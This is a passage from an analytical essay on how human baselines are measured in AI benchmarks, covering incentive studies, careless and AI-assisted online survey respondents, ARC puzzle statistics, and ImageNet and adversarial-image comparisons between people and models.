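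The questions came from four standard tests of human error. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Base-rate questions might ask how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, and most people guess far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. The fourth test measured anchoring, which is how much an arbitrary number shifts a later estimate.

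The larger bonus made students spend 39% longer on each question, but their accuracy barely changed on most tasks.

| Task | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus | Largest gain the data allow, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 48% | 18 |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% | 18 |
| Wason task, numbers and colours | 19% | 14% | 3 |
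| Wason task, drinkers and their ages | 59% | 62% | 14 |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Anchoring also persisted with either bonus, as raising the arbitrary number by 10 raised students' estimates by about 5.

Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a first impression but doesn't give them a method they don't know. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check the sum and get 120. Doubting an answer about mammograms helps less if someone doesn't know how to combine the probabilities. Even for $130, students got more than half of the reflection questions wrong. The 68 economists and Harvard students who tried to predict the results expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and another 25% with the large one.

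The car wash question and the soup on the table are more like the bat and ball than the mammogram, so money should help most on questions like these. If a huge bonus raised people's accuracy by ten points on Studdiford and Lupyan's altered scenarios but didn't change it on the standard ones, the human drop would shrink from 13–18 points to 3–8, and people would look much less brittle. Ordinary pay would probably change little. Across the five tasks in the table, students were only about 3 points more accurate with the small bonus than with none, and that comparison is uncertain because the unpaid questions always came first.

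However, these students were in a laboratory and spent almost three minutes on each reflection question even without a bonus. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people who are already reading try harder, and is weaker evidence about those who aren't reading, such as an app user who wants to get back to a game.

### How many people answer carelessly

Estimates of careless answering depend heavily on the platform, the year and the definition. Justin Sulik puts the share of junk data at 5% to 10%, depending on the platform, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Webb and Tangney, however, concluded in 2022 that fewer than 3% of their 529 responses from Mechanical Turk (MTurk) came from real people.

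In *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) broke that figure down. Webb and Tangney had removed 193 people as ineligible, another 136 for failing a quiz about the consent form, and another 60 for not completing the study. Of the 140 people left, 16 (11%) failed the attention checks. Most of the missing 97% were therefore lost before the attention checks.

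Students are not necessarily more careful than online workers. Hauser and Schwarz gave both groups a survey with a block of text that included an instruction to ignore the question and type a set phrase. Among MTurk workers, 95% did so, compared with 39% of students who took the survey online for course credit. With a new version of the check, the figures were 96% and 26%. The workers were a select group, since each had at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or higher. They also had reason to learn to spot such instructions, because some researchers refused to pay people who missed them.

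Attention also affected how people responded to a small edit. Hauser and Schwarz asked people how much they would pay for a cold drink from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. The workers offered much more for the resort's drink, while the students' offers differed only slightly. Careless people can thus seem robust to an irrelevant edit because they haven't noticed it.

Those surveys date from 2013 and 2014, and MTurk's reputation has since declined. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) lists Hauser and Schwarz's result among the reassuring findings but warns of a growing literature with contrary findings. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts with a history of bad data between 2018 and 2023. When Litman's team showed these respondents pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% used the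 Indian English name ("brinjal"). Video interviews confirmed that they were people, many with poor English. Someone with poor English may try hard and still fail a riddle, an attention check or both.

### What attention checks select

An attention check catches people who skip the instructions. It can miss someone who has learned to spot checks but hurries through everything else, and it can remove sincere people after a single lapse. The standard for passing can also be stricter than it looks. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, a study of well-being, participants had to copy the word "fiSH" with the same capital letters. The researchers excluded 69 of 509 people (14%) for a wrong or blank answer, which would have included anyone who typed "fish".

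Hauser and Schwarz's third check used a short introduction to some routine personal questions to tell people to tick the first two options of the next question. Only 25.5% of workers and 2.2% of students passed. Researchers who used such a hard check to choose their human baseline could select for ability as well as attention.

For example, suppose everyone in a population reads carefully. Half are strong solvers, who get 90% right on the standard version of a task and 85% on the altered one. The other half are weak solvers, who get 60% and 40%. The population averages 75% and 62.5%, a drop of 12.5 points. If 45% of the strong solvers and 5% of the weak ones pass the check, a quarter of the people remain, and nine in ten of them are strong solvers. This group averages 87% and 80.5%, a drop of 6.5 points.

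The check has raised human accuracy and almost halved the human drop without removing any careless answers. A model that loses 12 points would look ordinary compared with the population but brittle compared with the people who passed. Most checks are much easier, so their effect should be smaller. Approval ratings can select people in the same way before a study begins, and Lewis and Mitchell accepted only workers with perfect ratings.

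Researchers shouldn't describe the people who remain after such exclusions as average adults. Reporting the scores before and after exclusions, as Webson and colleagues did for their fastest workers, lets readers see how much the exclusions change the scores.

### AI use by participants

Researchers also need to know whether a person wrote the answers. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated early on that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. That task is unusually tempting to give to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to riddles or multiple-choice questions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that up to 24% of participants in later work by Veselovsky's team used a model even after being asked not to.

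A program can also take a whole survey without human help. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It also named about 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. Passing these checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a respondent is human, though the experiment doesn't show that such programs are common. Westwood tested the program on surveys written for the purpose. Litman, whose company has a commercial interest in the question, argues that getting such a program past a platform's own security is much harder.

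Three studies from 2026 estimated how common AI-written answers are. All found far more suspicious responses on MTurk than elsewhere, although their figures differ widely.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific or similar | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Repeated pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% (Prolific) | 83.7% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Failing any of five AI-detection tests | 6% (Prolific) | 41% |
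| Prolific's study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) | A flag from Prolific's own detector | Under 1% (12 companies together) | About 16% |

The figures differ partly because the studies used different definitions. Xu and Malkin looked for anyone who had used AI to help write even one answer, while the other two studies mainly looked for programs that take the survey themselves. Small samples also matter, since Xu and Malkin's two percentages come from about 50 people each. Prolific paid for the study that reported the lowest figures, and outside researchers can't examine its detector.

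The best evidence that Prolific's failure rate is low comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 211 people in person. Of these, 2.4% failed, not significantly different from Prolific's 6%. Five other online sources had failure rates between 9% and 20%. The in-person testing also exposed bad detectors, and the researchers discarded several tests that more than 16% of the people in the room had failed. MTurk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many published human baselines come from it.

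### Why suspected AI users scored lower

In Xu and Malkin's survey about drones and privacy, only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the question correctly when the researchers tried them.

Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. The platform could also explain the gap. By the study's counts, about 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on MTurk, compared with 8 of the 153 others. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effects of AI use from those of MTurk's other problems.

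The responses that Prolific's detector flagged also showed poor comprehension. But when the researchers gave the survey to three chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures, so the flagged responses probably came from older, cruder programs. AI-written answers and bad answers are therefore separate problems, and a study can have both.

Two common defences against AI-written answers have weaknesses. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, so discarding the fastest participants would not have removed most of them. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, 29.4% of participants gave junk answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and at least 27.5% may still have used AI.

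### How AI-written answers change a human baseline

If a share u of the answers comes from a model with accuracy m, and people's own accuracy is h, then

observed human accuracy = (1 − u)h + um.

The observed drop is an average of the human and model drops with the same weights. AI-written answers therefore pull the human baseline towards the model's score on both versions of a task, raising it where the model is more accurate than people and lowering it where the model is less accurate.

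The altered riddles show both effects. If the nine models in that study had written a third of the Princeton volunteers' answers, the human score would have risen from 50.5% to about 62% on the genuine riddles and fallen from 80.5% to about 71% on the altered ones. People would have seemed better at riddles but more easily fooled when the trick was removed. Their 30-point gain on the altered versions would have shrunk to 9 points, and disappeared if the models had written 47% of the answers.

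AI-written answers can hide how hard an altered task is for people when the model that wrote them does well on it. Webb and colleagues' workers averaged 51.5% on letter-string problems with a reshuffled alphabet and a two-letter step, and GPT-5.4 later scored 97.3% on them. If GPT-5.4 wrote a fifth of the answers in a new sample of equally able people, the human baseline would rise to about 61%, and Qwen3.8-27B's lead over it would fall from 11 points to 2.

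The formula also means that if 6% of answers come from a model, the human score can move by at most 6 points. At Prolific's measured rates, contamination could change the result of a close comparison but couldn't produce the 27- to 40-point leads that Lewis and Mitchell's workers had over the models on the simplest letter strings. If some of those workers did use the models of the time, the true human lead was probably larger.

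Comparisons of the kinds of errors people and machines make are harder to protect. Rilla and colleagues warn that AI-assisted answers vary less than human ones, so studies comparing people with machines may rely on data that no longer clearly represents people. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers to an open question were more alike in meaning than the rest. If many participants consult the same model, they will repeat its mistakes, and errors that are not typical of people will start to look human. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for participants who answered like a model, but this check could miss someone who asked a chatbot only about the hardest questions.

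### Promising a model money

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of promised pay on models' scores, which suggests that a fair comparison with paid people may not require offering the model the same reward. It tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. The models averaged 68.1% when told there was no payment and 68.6% when promised $0.50 per right answer. With 3,680 answers in each condition, the difference is about 18 answers, well within chance.

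Many models can use more or less computation on a question, so Belotti and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust and always do as much as their design allows. They set the level of computation to "high" where possible and limited every answer to 2,048 tokens. A promise made no measurable difference under those settings, but the experiment doesn't show that the settings themselves make no difference. Extended reasoning helped models a great deal on Madhusudan and colleagues' nested sentences.

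A promise also had limited room to raise scores on these tasks. The models already averaged 90% or more on four of the eight. None was built around a tempting wrong answer, which was the only kind of error that the large bonus reduced in Nairobi. A promise could conceivably do more on questions like the car wash one.

When the instructions offer people and models the same bonus, the wording matches but the conditions still differ. A well-paid person with plenty of time is more comparable to a model with a large reasoning budget, and an unpaid app user to a model that has to answer at once. Neither match is exact, so researchers should report the model's reasoning settings along with the people's pay and time limits.

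Paying people more can also make AI use more attractive. Belotti and colleagues calculated that at $0.25 per right answer, a participant using any of the 23 models would earn more than the model cost to run. On an unsupervised platform, people can earn a large accuracy bonus either by thinking carefully or by pasting the question into a chatbot. Researchers who want to offer stakes like those in Nairobi will probably need to test people in a supervised room.

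## Average people and best performers on ARC puzzles

A human baseline also depends on the statistic researchers use to combine people's answers. The clearest case is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Human performance on ARC is either 64% or 99%, depending on which statistic researchers apply to the same people's answers to the same puzzles.

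Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, each digit is a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     0 0 0      5 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 3  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      0 0 7  →  ? ? ?
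0 0 0     2 0 3      6 0 0     6 4 0      0 8 0     ? ? ?
```

Every colour falls to the bottom of its column, so the answer has 5 8 7 in the bottom row and nothing above it. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Because each problem is new, ARC results show how well a solver performs, not how much performance drops when a familiar problem is altered, as in the riddle studies. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on an earlier competition, describes all versions of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

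### Two testers and 1,729 online workers

The highest human scores on the first version of ARC come from two people who tried the 100 private puzzles used in competitions and scored 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues don't describe the two further, but say that people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution" could solve over 97% of the puzzles.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (*H-ARC*, 2024) tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers on the 800 public ARC puzzles, 400 from the training set and 400 from the harder evaluation set. Most workers got five random puzzles and $10, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described its solution adequately. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. About ten to twelve people tried each puzzle.

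| Attempts | Training, average | Training, solved by someone | Evaluation, average | Evaluation, solved by someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The average worker scored 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles, about 33 points below the two testers. The testers were given the private puzzles, which are generally harder according to Chollet and colleagues, so puzzle difficulty can't explain the gap. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the workers' average by 16 points, but they were still far behind.

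About a quarter of the people assigned evaluation puzzles left before finishing, and 13.3% of the expected results were missing. The average score would be 55.9% if those people had failed every remaining puzzle and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic.

Even the higher figure leaves a gap of 28 points, probably because of differences in the people and how hard they tried. Among the workers, 33.8% solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Those who solved every puzzle were not necessarily as good as the two testers, because someone who solves 80% of such puzzles has a one-in-three chance of solving five in a row.

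### What "solved by someone" measures

If each person has a probability p of solving a puzzle and n people try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a puzzle that only one person in five can solve, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is 89%. This chance rises with the number of people tested, even if nobody gets any better.

LeGris and colleagues regard the averages as a measure of performance at a given rate of pay, and the 98.8% as closer to human competence, meaning what people can do in principle. The higher figure shows that almost every puzzle can be solved by someone who isn't an AI researcher. But Firestone uses competence in a different sense, to mean what one system can do, whereas ten people who each solve different puzzles have a joint score that none of them could reach alone.

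Counting a puzzle as solved if at least one entrant solved it also makes machines look better. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles, but the teams together solved 49%. Comparing 98.8% with 20% means comparing a panel of people with a single program.

In *H-ARC*, the size of the gap between people and machines in 2024 depended mostly on whether the human baseline was the average worker or all the workers taken together. The best system, which used GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs, solved 42.0% of the evaluation puzzles in two attempts. That was 18 percentage points below the average worker and 56 points below the workers' combined result.

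### When models passed people

As models improved, when they overtook people also depended on the choice of statistic. The table combines the scores that Chollet and colleagues report with those on the leaderboard in *Results*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark.

| Human figure for the first version | Score | A model that passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker, two attempts, missing answers counted as failures | 52.4% | MindsAI's competition entry, 55.5%, 2024 |
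| Average worker, three attempts, evaluation puzzles | 64.2% | Preview of OpenAI's o3, 76%, late 2024 |
| Average worker, three attempts, training puzzles | 76.2% | The same preview with more computation, 88%, late 2024 |
| Better of the two testers | 98% | Claude Fable 5, 98.5%, by June 2026 |
| Solved by at least one worker | 98.8% | None by 20 November 2026 |

The models therefore passed the average worker in 2024 and the better tester up to a year and a half later. By the last measure they are still below human, but only by 0.3 points. These comparisons are rough because the models solved hidden puzzles and the workers solved public ones. If the hidden puzzles are harder, the models passed the average worker somewhat earlier than the table suggests.

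The remaining gap to 100% probably has little to do with ability. Ten leaderboard entries from three companies score exactly 98.5%, so they may all be missing the same one or two puzzles.

### Equally close, but wrong in different ways

LeGris and colleagues also compared the workers' wrong answers with those of two systems, one based on GPT-4o and one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For wrong grids of the right size, they measured how much of the grid would have to change to make it correct. The average was 0.19 for people and for both systems. But for the same puzzle, a person's wrong grid and a system's wrong grid differed by 0.25 on average, more than either differed from the right answer. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and machines made substantially different errors.

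That measurement needs a human comparison, because two people who fail the same puzzle may also produce grids that are 0.25 apart. *H-ARC* doesn't report that distance. The types of error are better evidence. On the evaluation puzzles, 26.5% of people's wrong answers had the wrong height or width, compared with 8.3% for the GPT-4o system and 10.3% for Claude. People also more often copied a grid they had been shown, in 9.2% of their wrong answers, compared with 3.5% for the GPT-4o system and 1.6% for Claude.

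Some of these human errors may have come from difficulty with the interface or low motivation instead of poor reasoning, which could explain part of the difference. People started with a small black grid that they had to resize from a menu, and anyone who had given up could submit a copy of the test grid to move on.

A second attempt raised people's accuracy on the evaluation puzzles by 12 percentage points and the systems' by only 1 to 4. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. But people knew that their first answer was wrong, while the GPT-4o system chose its best few answers by a vote among its programs.

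A model that matched the workers' 64% could still show these differences. The top models on the leaderboard now make too few errors for much comparison, because a score of 98.5% means one or two errors per hundred puzzles.

### Keeping puzzles that two people solved

For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested people themselves. Between November 2024 and May 2025, they brought 407 people from a range of professions to a conference room in San Diego. Participants earned $115 to $150 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. No characteristic that participants reported, including occupation and experience with programming or puzzles, clearly predicted how well they did.

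The organisers advanced a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts. (About a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid.) This rule is a sensible way to remove broken puzzles, and it justifies the claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2, but it is very weak evidence of how well an average person would do.

Suppose that one person in five can solve a certain puzzle and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

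1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%,

so the puzzle will probably stay. A benchmark of such puzzles would be "100% solvable", yet an average person would solve 20% of it. Even the testers' own average would be too high, at about 28%, because the rule favours puzzles on which these particular testers happened to do well. To measure an average person, the organisers would have to give the final set to new people.

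Chollet and colleagues report that people's average success rate was 62% across all attempts, including attempts at puzzles the organisers later dropped. For the final set, it was 66% across attempts, or 75% when the results are grouped by puzzle. The leaderboard, however, listed the human score as 100%.

The LessWrong essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* objects that the leaderboard's human scores invite a false comparison between the two versions. The human score for the first version was 98%, which one person achieved on all 100 private puzzles. A reader who sees 98% followed by 100% would think the second version was slightly easier for people, although the organisers designed it to be harder. The second version's semi-private puzzles are hidden and used to rank commercial models. The essay estimates from a published chart that about 4.8 of the 9 or 10 people who tried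 each one solved it. That makes the human average 53% or lower, about the same as the 52.9% scored by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025.

The essay gives two reasons why the average might understate people's ability. First, participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles. Second, the organisers counted any puzzle that someone viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after a brief look counted as a failure.

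The second is ambiguity. If the test grid in the falling-colours example had two colours in one column, a solver couldn't tell whether to stack them or replace one with the other. If many puzzles had several valid answers, even a perfect solver would often miss the official one. The essay therefore predicted that no score would ever exceed 95%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, so ambiguity can't affect many puzzles unless models have learned the designers' preferences.

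Models may have learned something about the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using ARC's standard code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The organisers believe that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles, intentionally or not. The people in San Diego had only a short tutorial. A model that scores above them has passed the human average on these puzzles, but this is weaker evidence that it generalises to new problems as well as they do.

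### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a coloured grid. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has at least six levels.

The organisers tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Participants received $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they completed, and could spend at most 30 minutes on each game. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The organisers excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, and didn't count plays of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. Both exclusions probably raised the measured human success rate.

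The launch announcement compared people, who could solve 100% of the games, with the best models, which scored below 1%. As The Decoder pointed out, these figures are on different scales. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the models' figure measures efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count more, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

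At first, the human baseline was the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could then set a standard that good play couldn't match. The organisers switched to the median player among those who finished the level, which raised scores by only about half a point. If four out of ten finish, the baseline is the third-best player, and the six who failed have no effect on it.

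The average participant did much worse than "100%" suggests. ARC Prize lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) reached the end. The share ranged from all ten players in one game to 2 of 14 in another. Counting only completed games understates how well people did, because most of those 14 players came within a few levels of the end.

A fairer comparison gives people the same partial credit as models. The published results cover every player for five of the public games. Across those five, the players finished enough levels to earn an average of at most 67%, assuming none of them wasted an action. Their actual scores would be lower, and lower still on the private games, which the organisers made significantly harder.

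The models were still far behind people at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. The organisers stopped a model after five times the human median number of actions, so any level it completed was worth at least 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore finished at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted by their value. The scoring exaggerated the gap, but an average participant would have beaten these models under almost any statistic. New models did no better in the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

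### Memory between moves

The next objection was about how the models were tested. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the official harness, the software that shows a game to a model and carries out its moves, did not preserve GPT-5.6's reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 finished all six levels with OpenAI's. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had finished it.

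People remember why they made their last move, so preserving a model's reasoning seems to make the conditions more equal, as Firestone recommends. The organisers partly accepted this argument and now report scores both with a standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and with an adapter that uses the provider's own memory features. They defend the standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike and because they think a future general intelligence should succeed with it.

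ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. In one adapter run, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and they acknowledged that it had not. They said they were not claiming that GPT-6 was a general intelligence, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable.

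The visual format may also have favoured people. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games to text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, then cleared every level, and people lost their advantage in the number of actions. This suggests that some early failures came from difficulty reading a large grid rather than an inability to discover rules. It doesn't show that the official score was wrong, because the conversion changed some of the spatial logic and the public games are easier than the private ones.

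By late 2026, the best models had passed every measured human average. The scores in the table come from the foundation's leaderboard, except for the last column, which comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Solver | First version | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
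| People, average | 64.2% | About 53% to 66% | At most 67%, on five public games | The same |
| People, solved by someone | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | The same |

Smaller systems have also passed the human averages. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that ran without internet access on limited hardware. It scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards.

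With the standard harness, how GPT-6.2 compares with people still depends on which human statistic is used. Its score of 70.3% is well below the "100%" the organisers publish for people, but above the most the average participant could have scored on five easier games.

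## Trained labellers and hurried viewers on altered images

The best-known human score on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, came from one person, whereas the human averages on ARC came from hundreds. For each photograph, a person or model has to choose the right label from 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog. The original competition allowed five answers per image and counted the response as correct if any of them matched the label.

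The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described taking this test against GoogLeNet, a Google network, in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014). On the same 1,500 images, Karpathy got 5.1% wrong and GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong. A second annotator got 12.0% of 258 images wrong. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports that Karpathy had practised on 500 images and the second annotator on 100.

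GoogLeNet therefore did worse than one human and better than another. Because the sample was small, the second annotator's true error rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 17%, but even 9% is higher than GoogLeNet's. Practice is the obvious explanation for the gap between the two people, although they may also have differed in patience or knowledge of dogs.

In 2015, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper whose title included the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". Their system's lead over Karpathy was 0.16 points, or about two images in 1,500, and his score was uncertain by about a point either way. The system had roughly tied with one well-practised person and would have easily beaten the second annotator.

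Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of errors. The network had more trouble than Karpathy with small objects, abstract depictions and photographs altered with filters. Karpathy confused similar dog breeds and overlooked some of the available classes.

### Five labellers and new photographs

Karpathy's test measured accuracy, but not how much it drops when the images change. Shankar and colleagues measured both, using the original ImageNet photographs and a newer set called ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues had built the new set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by closely following the original collection process. The classes and the task were the same, so a person or model that recognises the objects should do about as well on both sets. But even the best models were about 11 percentage points less accurate on the new one.

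Five of the paper's authors served as the human baseline. They trained on 3,000 of the original images and did extra exercises, with immediate feedback, on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups. They also wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. Each labelled 1,000 images from each set in a shuffled order. They could consult the guide and 100 example pictures of every class, and spent a median of 26 seconds per image and up to 40 minutes on the hardest.

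Many photographs have more than one correct label. For example, a picture of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug. Shankar and colleagues allowed only one answer per image and counted it as correct if it matched any of the correct labels. The drops in the table were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Solver | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
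| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |

On the original images, the best model was more accurate than labellers A and B but less accurate than the other three. The choice of labeller hardly affects the verdict on brittleness, though, because every model lost at least five points of accuracy on the new images and no labeller lost as much as one. Labeller A was less accurate than AdvProp on the original images but more accurate on the new ones. With 1,000 images from each set, sampling error on a labeller's drop is about two points either way, so the labellers may have been slightly less steady than they look.

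Here, careful human testing strengthened the claim that models are brittle. If the models had lost accuracy because the new photographs were harder to recognise, the labellers should have lost some too.

The labellers had unusual advantages, however. Three of them had helped decide which labels were correct and had seen all the test images and their labels, then took a six-month break to forget them. The other two, D and E, had never seen the test images and still beat the best model on both sets, though D's lead on the original images was only 0.2 points. All five also reviewed the labels after the test, without seeing which answers had been theirs. Helping to decide the labels probably raised their scores, but it would have hidden a drop in human accuracy on the new images only if it helped them more on those images. Their training might have exaggerated a drop, because it used only original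 images.

No one gave the two sets of images to untrained people. Shankar and colleagues expect untrained people to score lower, but leave open whether their accuracy would also hold steady on the new images. Results from letter-string puzzles suggest that it might, since children scored well below adults but lost no accuracy on unfamiliar symbols.

Most of the labellers' errors were on animals. On the 590 classes of objects, labeller C was at least 99% accurate on both sets, while the best model scored 95% and 89%. All five labellers missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study missed the same 27 images, of which 19 showed objects. The two groups share only two images, both of dogs. A baseline of dog breeders might have made different mistakes, but would have been unlikely to miss the cup or the nail that all the models missed.

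Later work has questioned ImageNetV2's labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that nearly half of the images have more than one valid label, and that models do worse on those images when only one label counts. This probably explains part of the original 11-point drop, and the models lost 5 to 8 points under Shankar and colleagues' more generous scoring. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two judges checked 721 images that people had marked as mislabelled in an earlier relabelling, and they agreed about only 414. Wrong labels lower everyone's accuracy, though, so they can't easily explain why the models lost more accuracy than the labellers did.

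### Sixty-three milliseconds

Adversarial images test brittleness more severely than the ordinary photographs in ImageNetV2, and they are the main evidence of the critics whom Buckner answers. In the best-known kind, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a cat makes the classifier label it a dog. People who look at the same picture at leisure usually still see a cat.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people would make mistakes if they had less time to look. They fitted ten networks with a rough model of the retina, then created patterns that fooled all ten at once. The patterns were visible but didn't change what people thought the images showed when they had unlimited time.

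The 38 participants sat in a dim room and saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. A burst of high-contrast patterns followed, to interrupt further processing. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

Any added pattern might make a picture harder to see, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same pattern upside down. People did worse with the pattern the right way up. When the researchers split each person's results into pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes, accuracy was lower with the upright pattern in 61 of the 91 cases. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants saw an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed networks towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the answer the pattern pushed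 networks towards more often than chance would predict.

People and networks erred in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, report that people's accuracy fell by less than 10%. Between 57% and 89% of the time, the patterns fooled two networks that had not been used to create them.

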